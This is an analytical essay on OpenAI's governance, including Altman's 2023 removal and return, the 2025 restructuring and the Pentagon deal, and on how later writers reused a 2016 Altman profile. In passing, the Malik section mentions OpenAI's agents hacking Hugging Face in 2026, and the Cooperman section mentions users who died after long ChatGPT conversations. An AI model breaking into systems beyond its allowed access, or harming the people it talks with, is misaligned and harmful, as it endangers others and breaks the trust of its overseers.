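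In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On November 17 Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* called their reasons murky at the time. Farrow and Marantz later reported that Sutskever had put together seventy pages of Slack messages as evidence.

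Investors had no vote, but employees could leave, and Fortune (2023) reported that more than 700 of about 750 threatened to quit unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Microsoft offered to hire them. Many had a financial motive as well as loyalty, since OpenAI was about to let them sell shares at a high price. Sutskever changed sides. Altman was back within five days. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo remained on the new board.

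Directors who owed nothing to investors removed a chief executive they did not trust, as the 2016 design intended, but they could not keep him out. A board that can dismiss the chief executive only by losing the company has much less power than its bylaws suggest, and an elected board probably would not have done better against the same threat.

OpenAI later planned to take control away from the nonprofit. In April 2025 a group of legal scholars, nonprofit leaders and former employees objected in an open letter, *Not for Private Gain*, to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities there. They pointed out that OpenAI's legal purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and that building AGI was only a possible means to that. OpenAI partly backed down in May and said the nonprofit would stay in charge.

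The recapitalization in October 2025 made OpenAI's business an ordinary for-profit company in most respects, with no cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 percent of the company and appoints its directors, which gives it more control than a 26 percent stake normally would. But all except one of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they are mostly supervising themselves.

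Mowshowitz calls the removal of the cap on investors' profits one of the largest thefts in history, because investors received all the profits above the cap and gave nothing in return. He accepts, though, that the cap could not have lasted. It was valuable to the nonprofit only if OpenAI became enormously profitable, which seemed far-fetched in 2019 but much less so by 2025, when investors got rid of the cap.

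### Musk's lawsuit

Musk argued in court that Altman and the others had taken his donations for a nonprofit and then turned it into a business. In 2026 a jury found that he had missed the legal deadline for suing, which is counted from when a person learns of a wrong or should have learned of it. The finding therefore did not settle whether OpenAI's founders had broken their promises.

Musk was poorly placed to bring the complaint, because weeks before the launch he had suggested that a standard company with a nonprofit alongside it might be better, and in September 2017 he registered a for-profit company for OpenAI himself. But the early recruits had a complaint too. Farrow and Marantz reported that Altman told them OpenAI would remain a pure nonprofit, and some took large pay cuts to work there. What Altman owed them did not depend on what Musk wrote privately in 2015 or 2017.

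### Working with the Pentagon

Whoever runs OpenAI also decides which customers to serve, and in 2016 Altman was unsure about working with the American military. Chris Lynch, who ran a digital unit for Defense Secretary Ash Carter, told him it would have been good to talk about OpenAI. Altman said that he "unabashedly" loved his country, and as a student he had worked on drones for a military research agency. But he said there were "some things we will never do" with the Pentagon. *Chris Lynch and Sam Altman have/had a professional relationship*, an entry in LittleSis, a database of powerful people's connections, reproduces the passage. Altman also repeated a friend's joke that the Pentagon is rich but, luckily for everyone else, not very competent.

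OpenAI's published rules banned military uses until January 2024. Altman said that for a long time after that, the company planned on "non-classified work only" (Slashdot, *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic*). The plan changed in a week in February 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wanted no such limits. OpenAI then made its own deal with the Pentagon, which by Altman's account contained essentially the same limits (Fortune, 2026).

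Within days Altman told staff that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". He said new wording would bar the "intentional" use of OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, according to Fortune (2026). Newser's *Altman to OpenAI Staff* (2026) reported that he also told staff the company does not make the Pentagon's "operational decisions".

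Altman may well have had mass surveillance and autonomous weapons in mind in 2016, among other things. If so, he has kept his word on paper. But a ban on intentional surveillance leaves room for argument about intent, and a company that stays out of operational decisions will struggle to find out whether its customer is following the contract.

### A stipend for everyone

Altman also had a plan in 2016 for sharing the money, which was to pay everyone a stipend. Lashinsky quoted him as saying it would "free up that one person in a million who can create the next Apple". He was justifying a welfare program the way a startup investor would, since YC also funded whole batches of companies for the sake of a few big winners.

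In a 2021 essay, "Moore's Law for Everything", Altman proposed that the United States tax large companies and privately held land at 2.5 percent of their value each year and divide the proceeds among all adults. He estimated that within ten years each adult would get about $13,500 a year, slightly more than the official 2021 poverty line for a person living alone. Paying that to 250 million adults would cost about $3.4 trillion a year, half of what the federal government spent in 2021. If one recipient in a million created a new Apple, as he had reasoned, each new Apple would cost $13.5 billion a year in stipends, which might be worth the money. Without new policies, he wrote, most people would end up worse off than they were.

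A study that began at YC in 2016 tested a smaller version. Researchers gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and published the first results in 2024. The recipients worked a little over an hour less per week than a comparison group and spent more on needs such as food and rent. The results are useful evidence about poverty today, but we can learn little from them about a world with hardly any paid work.

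In 2024 Altman suggested "universal basic compute", under which everyone would own a share of the computing power behind an advanced AI and could use it, sell it or give it away. Unlike a monthly check, this would give people a stake in the technology itself. But they would have to sell computing power to pay their rent, and its price would fall as computers got cheaper, which Altman expects.

By April 2026 Altman believed less in basic income than he once had. He had already changed the way he talked about inequality. Cooperman noted that when Altman broke publicly with the Democrats in 2025, he said he wanted candidates to explain how everyone could "have the stuff billionaires have". Apart from taxes, the main formal way OpenAI now shares its profits with the public is through the Foundation's 26 percent stake, and the Foundation's directors choose who gets the money.

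## How later writers used the profile, 2020 to 2026

Later writers mostly returned to the same few sentences of the profile: Altman's list of survival supplies, his question about who gets to decide what happens to everyone else, and Paul Graham's remark that "Sam is extremely good at becoming powerful." Some went back to it because Altman had become famous and others because OpenAI was in a crisis, but the first to emphasize Graham's remark had neither reason.

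### Hoffman on Y Combinator

*Approval Extraction Advertised as Production* (Benjamin Ross Hoffman, 2020) reprinted the passage about Loopt that contains Graham's remark. In it, Friend explained why YC let Loopt into its first batch. Altman had passed what YC later called the young founders' test, whether someone that young could manage adults. Friend described him as quick to smile and quick to anger, mentioned his "early aura of consequence", and then quoted Graham. Graham was speaking in 2016, two years after he had made Altman president of YC, but Friend put the remark in a description of Altman at about twenty. It reads more like admiration than a warning.

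Hoffman used the profile to argue against Graham, who had just published the essay "The Lesson to Unlearn". Graham argued that schools train people to pass tests, and that founders carry the habit into business by trying to impress investors instead of making a good product. Hoffman replied that YC was itself one of the most important tests in Silicon Valley.

Most of Hoffman's evidence came from Altman's interview with the economist Tyler Cowen. YC chose companies after a ten-minute conversation, and Altman thought five minutes would usually be enough. He had once written a program to compare how fast founders answered his emails, and found that the best ones took minutes and the bad ones took days. He would have funded James Bond, but he would have funded Q, who builds Bond's gadgets, only if Q had a good co-founder. Hoffman concluded that YC selected people who were anxious to please whoever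 was judging them.

The email evidence is weaker than it looks, because Altman was comparing founders YC had already funded and could not remember the exact figures. Founders of failing companies may well put off writing to their investor, so slow replies could be a result of failure. The interview is better evidence. In ten minutes, an interviewer can learn how well a person talks but not much about how well that person builds things. Altman said that, as far as he knew, YC had never made a big mistake at the interview stage, but YC would rarely find out what the people it turned down could have done with its help.

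Hoffman's best evidence is Graham's admission in *Black Swan Farming*. Graham reckoned that a big winner could return 10,000 times YC's money, so YC could back a thousand failures for each one and still come out about ten times ahead. That meant it could take ten times as much risk as the investors at Demo Day. Even if the course tripled a startup's expected value, YC would be taking the right amount of risk if only 30 percent of a batch raised significant money afterward (three times one in ten). Graham knew the real share was far higher, and he admitted that YC "could never stand" a Demo Day with so low a share.

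This shows that YC knowingly favored startups that other investors would like, but not that those startups made nothing useful. Instacart and Stripe both went through YC, and many people pay for their services. Hoffman treats winning approval and making things as rival strategies, but most founders have to do both, and it is harder to fool customers for long than to fool investors during a three-minute pitch.

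Hoffman also said that Graham, who had written an essay called "Mean People Fail", then chose a successor with "a noticeable mean streak". The only evidence in the passage is Altman's temper and a joke about poisoning people's food, which is weak support. Loopt would have been a better example for his main argument, since it won over investors but not the public. Hoffman also called Altman the current head of YC, although Altman had left in 2019. Other writers later made the same kind of mistake, treating facts from 2016 as still true when they wrote.

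### Altman's fame in 2023

After ChatGPT's release, editors wanted articles about who Altman was. Analytics India Magazine's *SAM is the New ELON*, apparently from early 2023, presented him as the celebrity billionaire who would replace Musk. It turned the patch of land in Big Sur that he had mentioned in 2016 into a "purported bunker". His investment in nuclear fusion could power the bunker for years, it said, while another of his investments lengthened his life. Altman had mentioned no building in 2016, and later in 2023 he denied having a bunker.

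The magazine also quoted Altman's mother as calling him "an optimist yet a survivalist", which doesn't match what SFist quoted her as saying in 2016. The magazine's quotation joins two fragments with an ellipsis, and they don't fit together grammatically, so the second half may well be someone else's words. A few months later another journalist, Elizabeth Weil, attributed nearly the same thought to Altman himself.

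Elizabeth Weil's profile of Altman, *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age*, appeared in New York Magazine in September 2023. She quoted his "Why do these fuckers get to decide" remark, crediting Friend's profile, alongside his comment to her that he had "so much sympathy" for the view that OpenAI should be a government project. She thought media training had softened him.

Altman's manner had changed, but he was still asking the question. He told Weil that OpenAI was making technical progress on aligning AI with human values and that the harder problem was "Okay, whose values?" His answers had become vaguer than in 2016, when he talked of an elected board. At a conference in 2023, he suggested gathering "as much of humanity as we can" to agree on values, and then said the Buddhist teacher sitting next to him could write ten pages of them.

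Weil also wrote that Altman had bought "a prepper house in Big Sur" and stocked it with guns and gold. In the 2016 passage, Altman listed the supplies and the land separately and did not say he kept the supplies there. Weil interviewed Altman and people close to him, so she may have learned about a house from them.

### The November 2023 removal

Days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Fortune introduced him on November 21 as "a college dropout and doomsday prepper from Missouri who likes fast cars". It took the details about his prepping and some of his cars from the profile. In the profile, Altman named an AI attack and a war over scarce resources as separate possibilities, but Fortune described the war as a result of an AI uprising.

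The Deep Dive's *An Old Profile Reveals Sam Altman Has Guns and IDF Gas Masks* went further, since its full headline said the supplies were "In Case AI Takes Over". The article correctly quoted all three disasters that Altman's friends talked about, but it placed the passage after a Reuters report that OpenAI researchers had warned the board about a powerful discovery, in a letter Reuters had not seen. That placement makes a seven-year-old list of camping goods and firearms look like a precaution based on inside knowledge about AI, although the only evidence Altman had offered in 2016 was about bird flu.

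Kenan Malik (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Exploitation*, a column first published in the Observer, took the list as a sign that technology leaders think highly of themselves and poorly of everyone else. He argued that fear of a future machine takeover distracts people from the present, in which a few people already hold most of the power and use technology to keep it.

Altman's supplies support the first part of this a little, since he was preparing to save himself and his friends. They don't support the second part, because two of the three disasters had nothing to do with AI and storing antibiotics didn't distract the public. Malik also called the idea of machines holding power over people "speculation unwarranted by current developments", which was easier to believe in 2023 than after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026.

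Malik asked who defines the human values that AI companies say they will build in. Altman asked the same question in the 2016 profile, and it would have been a much better quotation for Malik to use. Malik, Fortune and The Deep Dive all quoted the passage about gas masks, although the dispute that week was about who controlled OpenAI.

### Reuse in 2024 and 2025

Gary Marcus quoted the remark about control in May 2024 and asked what had become of the elected board. This is a fair use of an old quotation because anyone can compare the stated plan with what happened next, though the comparison can't show whether Altman meant what he said at the time.

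In mid-2025, Max Towey quoted Graham's remark from the profile in *Is Sam Altman Playing Us?*, which tried to explain why Altman had appeared on podcasts more than 40 times in three years. Towey didn't name Friend or give the remark's original context. The quote came straight after a line Graham had written in 2008, that if you left Altman on an island of cannibals for five years, "he'd be the king". OpenAI was worth $300 billion by then, which made both remarks sound prophetic.

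Graham was taking a risk with what he said about Altman in 2008, when Altman was 23 and running a company that was going nowhere. By 2016 Altman was already powerful, partly because Graham had given him YC. Towey also writes that in 2009 Graham named Altman one of the five most "influential" founders of the previous thirty years, while Weil writes "interesting". Weil's word makes more sense, because Altman had influenced very few people by 2009.

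Jeannette Cooperman's September 2025 essay appeared while OpenAI was restructuring and facing questions about users who had killed themselves after long conversations with ChatGPT. She quoted the profile several times, including Friend's opinion that Altman's greatest weakness was his "utter lack of interest in ineffective people". She had good grounds for comparing Altman's 2016 remark about who decides with his recent answer to Tucker Carlson on the same subject, and for observing that he seldom made such concessions anymore.

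Her argument about the supplies was weaker. If Altman truly believed in unlimited progress, she asked, why "is he stockpiling" guns, gold and gas masks in "his prepper house"? Friend's list was nine years old, and the detail about the house seems to have come from New York Magazine, which she quotes elsewhere in the essay. She had more recent evidence, because she also quotes Altman's interview with Theo Von, in which he described his concrete basements. Even that would not show that he doubted progress, since people who expect a good future still buy insurance.

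| Date | Writer and occasion | What the writer took from the profile | Point it served |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Hoffman, replying to an essay by Graham | Graham on power | YC rewards winning approval |
| Early 2023 | Analytics India Magazine, Altman's fame | Supplies | Altman plans to outlive everyone |
| September 2023 | New York Magazine, Altman's fame | Who gets to decide | Altman now speaks more carefully |
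| November 2023 | Fortune, crisis over the removal | Supplies and cars | A quick sketch of Altman |
| November 2023 | The Deep Dive, crisis over the removal | Supplies | Altman has long feared AI |
| November 2023 | Malik, crisis over the removal | Supplies | Fear of doom hides who holds power |
| May 2024 | Marcus, dispute over OpenAI's safety committee | Elected board | OpenAI broke its word |
| Mid-2025 | Towey, Altman's fame | Graham on power | Ambition may explain the podcasts |
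| September 2025 | Cooperman, restructuring and user deaths | Supplies, who gets to decide | Altman's optimism is hard to trust |

### The 2026 investigation

In April 2026 *The New Yorker* published a second long article about Altman, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz spent a year and a half on it and spoke to more than a hundred people, including Altman about a dozen times. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quoted their summary of the memos that Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei and others compiled: "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

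In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz told David Remnick, the magazine's editor, that he and Farrow had found no single piece of conclusive evidence. Farrow gave an example of the more trivial cases. Colleagues understood Altman to be a champion table tennis player, then discovered that he was one of the worst in the office. Altman said he had probably been joking.

Other cases were more serious. In the extracts that Mowshowitz reprinted, an employee told a board member that Microsoft had launched an early version of ChatGPT in India without finishing a mandatory safety review. Altman had just briefed the board for hours without mentioning it. Executives also discussed getting countries to compete to fund OpenAI, so that a country would find it dangerous to refuse. Greg Brockman says he was not serious about this, and OpenAI dropped the idea after several employees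 talked about quitting.

Many people reporting the same fault is evidence, even if each story is small. But the witnesses had worked together and compared notes, so their accounts were not independent. Amodei and Sutskever also now run companies that compete with OpenAI, and Farrow told Remnick that Altman's rivals were pushing damaging claims about him that did not stand up.

The directors who had dismissed Altman demanded an outside inquiry as a condition of leaving, and the law firm WilmerHale carried it out. According to Farrow, in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, the firm briefed people orally and the public got only an 800-word press release from OpenAI. The secrecy also hurts Altman, because he cannot point to a written report that clears him.

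The blog post *Sam Altman profile misses the mark* (2026) criticized the article for containing very little that was new and for not forming a coherent whole.

Farrow and Marantz seem to have made little or no use of Friend's profile. Neither mentioned it to Remnick, and it does not appear in the long extracts that Mowshowitz and John Gruber reprinted. They may have cited it in passing, but for Altman's early views they relied on his 2015 blog post and his email to Musk about a Manhattan Project for AI. Those are better evidence than the profile because Altman wrote them himself and nobody else chose which sentences to keep.

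Marantz concluded from the change since then that "either you were lying then or you're lying now". Remnick suggested that something in the research might have reassured Altman. Marantz answered that Altman had not made that argument and had simply redefined the problem. That answer is a little unfair, because Altman told Ross Andersen in 2023 that one of his earlier fears had been naive. An old statement shows what Altman was willing to tell people at the time. If a later one contradicts it, he changed either his mind or his pitch, and working out which takes other evidence, such as what he was telling colleagues in private.

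### Altman's and Graham's replies

Altman replied on his blog a few days later, after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. He called the article "incendiary", according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. He said he was not proud of being "conflict-averse" or of how he had handled the fight with his old board, and he apologized to people he had hurt. He had given Farrow a similar explanation, saying that he tried too hard to please people but had at least partly got over it. Some investors who had supported his return in 2023 told Farrow they doubted he had.

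Platformer objected to another part of the post, in which Altman asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric" about AI. Altman and other chief executives had spent a decade warning that AI might end humanity, and the columnist saw no reason for the public to stay calm now that it believed these warnings.

Graham replied too, because Farrow and Marantz had revisited how Altman left YC. They reported that by 2018 several partners had complained to Graham about Altman, and that Graham later told colleagues "Sam had been lying to us all the time." Gruber collected the replies in Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026). Graham denied that YC had removed Altman. He said that Jessica Livingston had told Altman to choose between YC and OpenAI, and that either choice would have been fine. He remembered telling a partner that Altman was "either out of touch or lying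 to us", because Altman had said all the partners were happy. He added that the next president had also told him the partners were happy, and was mistaken too.

The two accounts are closer than Graham's annoyance suggests, and Mowshowitz thinks the denial does not really contradict the article. Graham had told Farrow and Marantz that he and his colleagues could not legally fire anyone and could only "apply moral pressure", which does not sound like offering someone a free choice. But saying someone is "out of touch or lying" about one subject is much milder than saying he lies all the time, and without a recording nobody can tell which version Graham gave his colleagues.

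Gruber noticed that Graham never said he thought Altman was honest. A month later, citing an unnamed person who knew several OpenAI investors, Gruber reported that YC owned about 0.6 percent of the company. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, that stake was worth just over $5 billion. He thought journalists should disclose the stake when they quote Graham on Altman's character, which seems right. But his claim that Graham personally had billions at stake went beyond his evidence, because he did not show how much of YC's holding was Graham's.

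Graham had no such stake when he spoke to Friend in 2016, since OpenAI was then a nonprofit without shares, though he had a reason to praise the man he had picked to run YC. In any case, he was saying that Altman was extremely good at becoming powerful, which a truthful person can also be. The directors in 2023, and Farrow and Marantz in 2026, were asking whether Altman was honest.
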